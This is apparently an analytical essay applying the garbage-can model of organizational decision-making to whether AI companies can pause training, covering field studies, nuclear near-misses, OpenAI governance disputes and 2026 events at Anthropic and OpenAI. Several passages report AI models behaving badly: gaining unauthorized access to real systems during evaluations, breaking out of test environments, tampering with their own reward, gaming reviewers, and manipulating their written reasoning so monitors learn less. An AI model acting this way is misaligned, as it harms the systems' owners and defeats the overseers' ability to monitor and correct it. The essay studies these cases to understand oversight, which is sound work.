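Knudsen and colleagues tested the 1972 program's assumptions about how people behave. They had 64 volunteers play their reduced version of it in groups of four. A screen showed how much effort each open choice required and how much the group had already put into it. In each of ten periods, every player gave a fixed amount of effort to one choice without knowing what the others would do, while the computer moved the problems. The more problems a group solved, the better its members' chance of winning 14 euros. Each group played ten rounds, always with the same order of arrival.

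The players made 62 percent of their choices by flight or oversight, against 60 percent for the program. They solved 2.98 problems on average, against the program's 2.64. Knudsen and colleagues call this a notable success for the theory. The match may be this close partly by luck, because the players faced a single order of arrival, whereas the program's figure averages many orders that gave quite different results.

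The players also followed the program's central rule only loosely. They went to the choice closest to a decision 57 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance when two choices are open. In 34 percent of cases they went to the one furthest from a decision. Knudsen and colleagues then simulated participants who chose entirely at random, and these solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as participants who followed the rule. The share of flight and oversight fell to 42 percent. Results also improved as more of the simulated participants always took on the hardest choice. A good deal of the model's poor results therefore comes from sending everyone to the easiest choice, and an organization could presumably do better by assigning someone to stay with the hardest.

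The order of arrival never changed, so the experiment cannot show whether timing matters when real people make the choices. Even with timing fixed, groups solved anywhere from none to 13 of the 16 problems, a much wider range than reordering the arrivals had produced in the program. The way people divided their attention could matter more than the order of arrival. Results did not improve over the ten rounds, and interviews afterwards suggested that players who kept adjusting their tactics had confused the others.

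### Deadlines and attendance in real organizations

March and Olsen collected the best-known field studies in *Ambiguity and Choice in Organizations* (1976), which came out of a project on decision-making in educational organizations. The Stanford Graduate School of Business says the project aimed to understand how organizations cope with unclear goals, poorly understood methods, and participants who "wander in and out". This evidence therefore comes from settings that the theory's creators thought suited it.

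Stephen Weiner's chapter, *Participation, Deadlines, and Choice*, follows the San Francisco school district as it planned the desegregation of its elementary schools. District officials had endorsed integration in principle, but neighborhood opposition to busing held up any action. *Comparative analysis of the eight cities*, a study of efforts to desegregate city schools, had placed San Francisco among the three least successful on all three of its measures. Then, in *Johnson v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let desegregation wait beyond the start of term on September 8, because the law did not permit a delay.

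Weiner found that the deadline changed who took part. As meetings multiplied, people with jobs could not keep up, and much of the work fell to people who were free during the day, many of them middle-class white women. Those who kept coming learned the details, which made them more useful and got them more involved. Weiner called this a "competence multiplier". The approaching deadline also left little room for new problems.

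Attendance in San Francisco thus shaped the plan, and free time shaped attendance, much as the theory holds. But the court had already decided that there would be a plan. People had brought a grievance to court, and it produced a deadline that the district could not ignore, which cannot happen in the simulation. This example supports the garbage-can account of how a group works out the content of a decision, but counts against the idea that the problem had to wait for an occasion that existed for some other reason.

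James March and Pierre Romelaer studied university decisions in *Position and Presence in the Drift of Decisions*, in the same volume. The subject of a decision tended to shift as people joined and left, so those who stayed with it had an advantage. They compared the process to soccer on a round, sloping field with several goals, where players come and go and kick whatever ball is near them toward the goals they like. Readers of the model most often forget the slope, which makes some results more likely than others even though nobody on the field could predict where a particular ball will end up.

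According to Alexander, in *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts*, March and Romelaer thought that traditional studies of decisions favor those that matter greatly to the participants and take place in a well-structured setting. Alexander conceded that his own three cases had this bias: American policy in Vietnam, the site of London's third airport, and the work of a University of Wisconsin task force. If March and Romelaer were right, researchers have probably underestimated how often decisions drift. But pausing a large training run matters to the participants about as much as any decision a company makes, so what happened to minor university business may be a poor guide to it.

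John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adapts the garbage-can model to policymaking in the American federal government. It draws on 247 interviews about health and transportation policy, conducted over four years with people in and around the government. Kingdon described problems, policy proposals and politics as developing largely separately until a "policy window" allows someone to join them. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a program comes up for renewal. Others open because a problem has become pressing, which cannot happen in the 1972 simulation. Kingdon also gave a large role to people who cannot choose when a window opens but keep a proposal ready for years and push it when one does.

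A decision can also change as people carry it out. DiBella's *Planned Change in an Organized Anarchy* examines an international organization that fitted the description of an organized anarchy. Its managers decided to set up divisions according to where its program offices were, but the plan evolved as staff carried it out and had results that nobody had anticipated. Many people also have to carry out an order to pause, including those who must work out which smaller training runs it covers.

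### Regular results from disorderly choices

In *The Lid on the Garbage Can* (1989), Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass tested the model on publishers of college textbooks. Textbook editors work with an unclear technology, in the sense of the 1972 paper, because they have no dependable way to tell which manuscript will become a successful book. If chance encounters settled what got published, textbooks should differ widely. Levitt and Nass found instead that institutional constraints gave the publishers' decisions a regular pattern. For instance, a professor who has taught an introductory course in a certain order for ten years might want a book in that order, and an editor who knows this might ask for one no matter who attends the meeting.

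The finding can hold even if the meetings are disorderly. People may come and go, and arguments may break off halfway, while outside expectations rule out most of the possible results. A regular series of decisions therefore does not prove that a company weighs evidence carefully, and the result of a muddled meeting was not necessarily up to chance.

Routines inside the organization can have a similar effect. *Ambiguities in organizations and the routines of behavior and change* (2015) argues that everyday routines may shape even fairly loosely connected organizations as much as ambiguity does. The 1972 simulation does not model routines, since its participants have no memory and form no habits. A lab that has delayed three releases to finish its security tests may delay a fourth because that has become the normal procedure.

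Disorder need not lead to poor results. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (2021) contrasts American policymaking in the 1960s and 1970s, which seemed chaotic but produced a historic record of legislation, with that of the early 2000s, which was orderly and hierarchical but legislatively ineffective. The comparison casts doubt on the assumption that a tidier chain of command makes an organization better at dealing with its problems, though too much else changed in American politics over those decades for it to establish a cause.

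### Nuclear weapons and the disciplined organization

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) applied the model to accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Unlike the cases above, these involved machines that could kill people. The book draws on formerly classified archives.

Sagan compared two schools of thought about dangerous technology. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack between one event and the next. High reliability theory holds that good design and management can prevent them. Sagan put the garbage-can model on Perrow's side because it explains why an organization might fail to notice or act on a danger. *The garbage can model* (Milan, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Sagan restated the three properties of organized anarchies and observed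 that key meetings "may be dominated by biased, uninformed, or even uninterested personnel".

The nuclear forces were a hard test for this view because their members were under military discipline and their superiors cared intensely about preventing an accident. Yet in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force launched an Atlas missile from California on a test flight scheduled before the crisis began. An observer might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), so the danger passed partly because Moscow could not see the launch. In the model's terms, this comes close to a decision by oversight, because the test went ahead as scheduled and nobody connected the crisis to it.

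Another of Sagan's episodes from the same week is harder to classify. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the launch signal instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. Sagan took the near miss as evidence of how close the system was to disaster. A defender of the Air Force could answer that someone did stop the planes. Both readings fit the facts, because in any near miss something goes wrong and something else prevents the worst.

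Much of Sagan's evidence also supports Perrow more than it supports Cohen and colleagues. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. Bombers flew there to watch the station in case the Soviet Union attacked it. If the plane had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for an attack. The flights were a safeguard that created a new danger, and they would have created it regardless of who attended the planning meetings. Of the three episodes, only the Atlas launch is clearly a matter of timing.

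In his closing passage, which *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, Sagan concluded that the military had performed with "less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the inherent limits of organizational safety for the shortfall, not incompetence. The second half of his conclusion deserves as much weight as the first, because if attention in the nuclear forces had drifted as freely as it does in the simulation, decades without an accidental nuclear explosion would be very hard to explain.

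High-reliability researchers think they can explain such records. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began this work by closely observing hazardous organizations in normal operation, and Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits this approach with revitalizing the study of high-risk organizations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of the researchers' view, which is that organizations that are "properly designed and managed" can compensate for well-known human frailties. Leaders of these organizations put safety first and say so consistently. The organizations keep several independent channels for communicating and deciding, train constantly, study near misses, and give authority to the people closest to a danger.

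That last practice bears directly on the garbage-can model. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying immediately if something looks wrong, without asking a superior or waiting for a meeting. In the model's terms, a problem on the flight deck creates its own choice opportunity, and the person who noticed it is already present and has the power to decide.

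In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte objected to Sagan's portrayal of his group. The Berkeley researchers had described how certain organizations achieved very good records, and in his view they had never promised that copying those organizations would make others safe. This makes their findings easier to defend but less useful to anyone hoping to apply them elsewhere. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) contend that the two schools talked past each other and confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, so a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be dangerous if the designers specified the wrong thing. A launch review that meets on schedule every month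 and completes its checklist is reliable in this sense, even if the checklist omits the danger that matters.

Carrier crews also have advantages that an organized anarchy lacks by definition. They agree on what a good landing is, they have watched thousands of them, and the same trained people work in the same positions every day. Their record therefore does not refute the garbage-can model, but it does show that large organizations doing dangerous work can prevent the conditions for organized anarchy, at least for tasks they repeat often enough to understand.

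People can attend to a warning and still respond to it wrongly. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, senior NASA managers with the power to respond knew that foam had struck it during lift-off. According to *High reliability organizations*, they dismissed the evidence by grouping it with the many earlier debris strikes that had done no great harm. Someone who knew only that the warning had no effect might easily have blamed bad timing rather than the managers' misjudgment.

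### When a problem can stop the work

The carrier deck crew had a rule that let a newly noticed danger interrupt the schedule. No such rule linked the missile crisis to the test-flight schedule, and the Atlas launch went ahead on its planned date. Both cases come from the American armed forces, so discipline in general cannot explain the difference. Two cases from different services and decades cannot establish a law, but they suggest that an organization can be highly disciplined in one activity and still carry out another on schedule despite a new danger.

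The strongest evidence that timing alone can change an outcome still comes from the simulations, because only there did researchers change the order of events and hold everything else constant. Field researchers could not rerun the San Francisco plan with the meetings moved to the evening, or the missile crisis with the Atlas test a week later. The field studies do suggest which parts of a decision are open to chance. In San Francisco, a court had fixed when the schools must change, but participants' free time influenced what the plan contained. At the textbook publishers, outside expectations narrowed what any meeting could produce. If an AI company is similar, the length and scope of a pause may depend on who attends the meetings, even where a rule or an outside authority has already required one.

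## Whether AI companies meet the model's conditions

An AI company fits the garbage-can model only to the extent that it lacks the agreed aims, well-understood methods and stable membership that a carrier crew has. Events in 2026 provide evidence on all three, but most of it comes from the companies themselves or from people who had just left them, and nobody gathered it to test the theory.

### Preferences

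In the garbage-can model, a company's preferences are unclear only if someone who knew all its aims still couldn't work out what it should do. A company can have several aims and still have clear preferences. An airline wants its flights to be safe, punctual and profitable, but its pilots know that they must stop if an engine fails early in the take-off run.

Anthropic's aims come fairly close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "middle way" of building carefully while succeeding commercially, and says the company had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. This ranks the aims, but it doesn't specify how much revenue Anthropic would give up for how much safety. The stock listing made that question harder to avoid. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81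 billion, the most on record, and that the shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying training, and the shares rose on the news, according to Nolan. Caution and shareholders' interests did not visibly conflict on that occasion, but a six-week delay is a mild test of which aim comes first, and shelving a finished model for a year would be a much stronger one.

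OpenAI has ranked its aims too. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, lists three priorities: building an automated AI researcher and using it to work on alignment, delivering the scientific and economic benefits of AI, and giving individuals a powerful AI of their own. Pachocki calls the first by far the most urgent, and the ranking affects what the company does. OpenAI believes its models would get better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that skill, but it has not made this a priority.

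The first priority contains an internal conflict. OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors, because Pachocki sees no other way to remain at the frontier. But he does not endorse a great acceleration as the right course for researchers collectively. There is a similar gap at Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, while Amodei recommends that legislation require at least 60 days.

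The two positions can be consistent. A shopkeeper may want a law that closes every shop on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes. Some of these companies' preferences may likewise look unclear only because they depend on what rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more critical and argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence draws other companies into racing too. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. If so, the company's stated aims are a poor guide to its choices, though this conclusion rests on Mowshowitz's own judgment of each choice.

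The best evidence of clear preferences is a public list of goals with deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to a large program of security improvements by July 2027, and says that publishing such goals should help people in different departments coordinate. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of having, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but finished in October. On biological weapons, its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. An observer could tell beforehand what the company wanted and check afterward whether it had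 happened.

Anthropic's changes to its roadmap also bear on whether it has clear preferences. It moved the deadline for one security project from May to September because it judged that the same people would do more good on another security goal, which shows a preference between the two. In October it retired its alignment goal in its existing form to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. One measure under that goal, a check of training data against the company's written principles for its models, had found nothing that other reviews missed. Dropping that check was sensible, but the change left the alignment heading without a target date, while the security goals kept theirs. The change resembles the 1972 description of organizations that find out what they want partly by acting.

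A company's published rules also don't fully predict what it will do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed slowing some training and testing after having argued that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. In this case the company was more cautious than its rules required. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the slowdowns at both companies but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed predictable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

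### Methods

Developers create a frontier model's behavior by repeating a simple optimization step many times on an enormous amount of computing power, rather than by writing it line by line, and then study the result. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares the study of models to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but not the whole. On this account, large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spoke of "growing" models in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

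The essay's statement most relevant to a pause is that, as of September 2026, no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, a rival lab, similarly wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

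Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading the reasoning they write down while they work. Pachocki gives three reasons why the company can rely on this less than before: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that trainers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Each advance in a lab can thus weaken the methods that people used to judge the previous model. The universities in the 1972 studies also had unclear methods, but teaching did not become harder to understand with each year's students.

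Anthropic's experience shows that people can dismiss a correct warning even when it reaches them in time. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks, called environments, and receives rewards for success. Some environments are faulty and let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged suspect environments and people then decided whether each flag was justified. In some cases the reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training. These reviewers had the power to act on the warnings but misjudged them, as the NASA managers did with Columbia. In a separate assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe,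 and called the subject "unsettled science".

How to build capable models is better understood. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw consistent returns from more computing power around 2017 and reorganized its research around a few methods that could use more of it. More recently, the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern", and Axios reports that it announced in September that it had succeeded. Setting and meeting such goals requires some understanding of its own methods.

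Even on safety, the companies are learning about causes. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's public models. This controlled comparison identifies one cause of dangerous behavior, although Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only one.

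Companies' understanding of capability is also limited. Pachocki also notes that easily measured abilities improve faster than those that are hard to quantify, and that it is becoming difficult to know exactly how capable a model is. A planned gain in coding might bring an unplanned gain in breaking into computers. Still, the methods for making a model stronger are clearer than the methods for telling whether it is safe, which probably affects discussions inside a company. People who propose a larger training run can bring a forecast based on earlier runs, while people who want to delay it may have only a worrying pattern and a judgment about what it means.

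### Participation

By August 2026, several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, who had been head of ethics for less than a year. The article does not give their reasons.

Departures like these differ from the coming and going that the theory describes, such as professors at Irvine missing one meeting and coming to the next. A head of safety who resigns misses every later meeting. The company can appoint a successor, but it may lose the former head's memory of earlier warnings and standing with colleagues, neither of which the 1972 simulation represents.

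People may also leave because of a decision, which simulated participants never do. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that people might be unable to control. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued to Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If managers expect resignations, the people who might resign can influence a decision without attending the meeting.

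OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, which became public on October 1, is harder to interpret because the company and the employees disagree about the reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that she had asked for the access to be removed when she no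 longer needed it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejects this. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denies abandoning its safety commitments. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

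On either account, managers chose to remove three particular people, so the case is poor evidence of fluid participation. It may be more relevant to the access structure, the rules for which problems people can raise at which occasions. The three wrote in their joint letter that the way they were dismissed was making current employees afraid to speak. If so, an employee might not raise a concern at a launch review even though the written rules allowed it. In the simulation, this would mean changing some of the ones in the access table to zeros. So far, the public evidence for this effect comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed.

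Anthropic has moved far more people than OpenAI dismissed. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Most work on new product features stopped. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company later moved dozens of technical staff, and in November it announced the move of more than 100 others. Rojas reports that both groups came from the teams that train and run its models, and that the first group moved indefinitely.

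Planned reassignment of this kind is nearly the opposite of the 1972 program's rule, which sends participants to the easiest choice. Anthropic sent people to difficult work and, in the April effort, kept them there until they met a standard. That is closer to the more successful variant that Knudsen and colleagues simulated, in which some participants always worked on the hardest choice.

Planning did not remove the shortage of attention, however. Anthropic acknowledges that the April effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. The company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during such evaluations, and the earliest incident occurred in April, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US House of Representatives. The effort did not necessarily cause the gap, since nobody may have been watching those evaluations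 closely before. But Cohen and colleagues' remark that every entrance is an exit somewhere else applies to planned moves too.

### Earlier worries about stopping

By 2023, people concerned about AI safety were discussing how hard it would be for a lab to stop a project. A common plan was to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, checking at every step whether the next was safe to run. Skeptics pointed out that this could fail for organizational reasons even if the science worked. Signs of danger may be subtle, and people are slow to notice evidence that would force them to abandon a major project. A manager who stops a project has to leave the staff idle, let them find other work (which may be just as risky), or spend time inventing tasks for them when the manager's full attention should be on the dangerous model. Employees who fear for their jobs will press to resume,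 and researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a rival.

Like the garbage-can model, this argument assumes that attention is scarce. The skeptics thought safe conduct had to be among a company's top three priorities, because the seventh item on a list gets no attention in practice. But their argument relies on motives such as ambition, fear and loyalty to a project, which the 1972 simulation leaves out. These motives could keep a lab from stopping even if every warning reached the right meeting on time.

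When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. This partly solved the problem of idle staff. A freeze on one part of training leaves plenty of related work, but keeping staff busy would be harder during a longer halt to all training.

### Whether the streams are independent

The garbage-can model also assumes that problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities arrive largely independently. In an AI lab, one event often produces several of them. A new AI model may behave dangerously, needs a launch date, and creates work for testers and security staff, all at about the same time.

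The organization worked by hand from the 1972 timetables left seven to ten of its 20 problems unsolved, only because the streams were independent and those problems arrived after their choices had closed. If each choice instead enters in the same period as its own two problems, as when a model's faults come to light during its own review, the participants always have enough energy to solve both problems at once, and they solve all 20.

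Choices and problems that arrive together can also cause trouble. If three choices and their six problems enter in the same period, the problems need twice the energy that the participants can supply. Under the program's rules, all ten participants go to the same choice, so they complete one choice per period and finish in three periods while the remaining choices wait. A lab that had promised customers all three launches after the first period would have to break its promise or approve two of them with known problems unsolved. In such a lab, a warning may reach the right review and still go unaddressed because the launch that produced it has also used up everyone's time.

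Something like this happened with Anthropic's training environments. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them, and that faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix or remove them. The work that made models more capable was also creating the problems. The April freeze slowed the arrival of new faults while staff dealt with the old ones. An organization in the simulation can't do this, because problems enter on a fixed timetable whatever it does.

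A problem can also create its own choice opportunity. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and they saw other signs that it was gaming its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. The evidence interrupted the work, much as a sailor's warning stops flights on an aircraft carrier, although three days is a small loss.

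The independence assumption holds fairly well for the timing of other problems, which had little to do with the company's own calendar. The April incident went undetected for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then the incident was not even a latent problem, because nobody at the company had recognized it. OpenAI's announcement determined when the problem entered, and a later announcement might have delayed its discovery.

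Solutions are harder to separate from problems, because a lab's main product can be both. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI systems. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' example of people who have computers to offer and look for uses for them. The argument may still be right, just as computers did help with payrolls, and Pachocki adds that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness. But a company that already builds powerful models has a reason to favor this solution whatever the problem is.

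### Decisions that fit the model

The garbage-can model fits best when a lab must interpret an ambiguous sign of misalignment and decide whether to continue training an AI model or let staff use it. Suppose the AI model performs well but sometimes gives reasons that do not match its actions. The company wants the performance but fears the mismatch, no accepted test measures how serious the mismatch is, and the company's conclusion may depend on which specialists are free to investigate that week. Choosing new alignment goals has the same features but is less urgent.

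Decisions about computing power and security fit the model poorly. A company can forecast roughly what a larger training run will achieve, and it can give a security team a list of improvements and check whether the team has made them. An obvious break-in is also unlikely to fit the model once somebody has noticed it. Hardly anyone inside the company will argue that the break-in was acceptable, some of the remedies are familiar, and the event brings people together to deal with it.

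A release decision falls between these cases. Product plans may fix its date, and OpenAI's 2025 rules named a final decision-maker, so the timing and the person in charge need not vary much. The evidence about the AI model's safety may still be ambiguous, and the people who understand it best may have moved to other work or left the company. The chief executive's attendance would then matter less than whether anyone present could explain the test results.

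## Board meetings, launch dates and who was in the room

The best-documented decisions of this kind before 2026 come from OpenAI. They were about product launches and, in one case, who should run the company. None was about pausing training, but they involve the accidents that matter in the garbage-can model, such as when a board met, when a launch was due and who took part.

Much of the evidence is testimony from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial in spring 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does not establish whether each witness remembered events correctly.

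The dramatic cases are also well documented, because lawyers ask about firings and employees talk to reporters about launches that alarmed them. Outsiders would probably never learn of a launch review that quietly postponed a product, or approved one on a day when its main critic was away. The OpenAI cases can show that attendance or a date affected particular decisions, but not how often that happens.

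### Launches that bypassed a board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2022 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole business. MacLellan (2023) explains in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission and that the main investors had no power on the board.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, said on a podcast that nobody had told the board beforehand, as the South China Morning Post reported. She repeated this under oath at a trial in 2026, testifying that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis is close to Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness,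 but her account matches Toner's on this point.

OpenAI's managers made the decision to launch, and the public record does not show whether any of them raised a concern. The launch went ahead before the directors could raise any problem, but it was not a decision by oversight on their part because they were never given a choice to make. They were absent because of the decision structure, which here may have been a habit rather than a written rule. Even a board meeting the day before would have changed nothing unless somebody had mentioned the launch.

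Even well-informed directors might have approved launching ChatGPT. OpenAI released it quietly, and public enthusiasm grew over the following days and weeks. A director who asked about the risks beforehand would have heard about a modest chatbot, because nobody yet knew how many people would use it.

The second case involves the "deployment safety board" that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, jointly ran to review new models for major risks before public release. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described how Microsoft bypassed the board. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned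 of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users and did nothing to stop a wider release.

A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Later reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal supports Kokotajlo on the main point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Hagey found that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allowed the India test without the safety board's approval and did not tell the directors about the breach.

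If Kokotajlo and Hagey are right, the India test and the release of ChatGPT were separate decisions, and the India test is closer to a decision by oversight. The companies had set up a safety board where problems could be raised, but the test began without anyone submitting the model to it. The timing of the board's meetings was not the cause, because meeting a week earlier or later would have made no difference unless someone submitted the model.

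The safety board knew about Bing's odd behavior by the time of the wider release, so that release was not a decision by oversight. Its members may have judged the behavior tolerable, or they may have had no open decision at which to raise it, which would make it a latent problem in the model's terms. Kokotajlo's account is compatible with both explanations. He also said the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. If so, a review held on time might have led to the same release.

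In another episode that winter, the directors did receive information about a safety review, but it was wrong. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from Hagey's book, recounts that Altman told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors had no reason to discuss a question that Altman had presented as settled, so better attendance would not have helped, although a director who asked to see the approvals could have reopened it.

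### The four votes against Sam Altman

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 depended more clearly on who was in the room. The board once had nine members. Mowshowitz counts five of them as loyal to Altman, not including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

Three of the five left during 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned in March, citing a conflict of interest with an AI company he had helped to start. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reports that Altman had insisted on the departure. Zilis left the same month, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left later to run for president. That left Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Sutskever; and the independent directors Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They disagreed for months about who should fill the empty seats.

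On November 16 Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman. Their four votes were a majority because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. If all three departed directors had stayed and backed Altman, and Altman could vote on his own dismissal, the motion would have failed five to four. If only two had stayed and backed him, the vote would have tied.

This calculation assumes that the departed directors would have been loyal to Altman, which is doubtful for Zilis. She testified that the first concern she raised internally about him was over ChatGPT's unannounced launch. She also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that Altman and Brockman had invested in. But she sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal. If she had stayed and joined the four, even a board of nine would have removed him by five votes to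 four.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not planned it because, until the departures, a majority of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman and it wasn't feasible. Solutions can also exist before there is an occasion for them in Cohen and colleagues' model, but the participants in their simulation cannot watch for the occasion, as Sutskever did. He behaved more like the advocates in Kingdon's study of federal policy, who keep a proposal ready until a window opens. Chance affected when the window opened, since the directors left for different reasons, but Altman had helped to open it by pushing Hoffman out.

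### How the case against Altman grew

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as Fortune (2026) reports. The directors were concerned about a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their supervision. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events" in a deposition that The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, recalls in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and for tax reasons.

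In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI, and Altman held one-on-one talks with directors about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, according to The Decoder, they realized he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. Toner said the directors were by then already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

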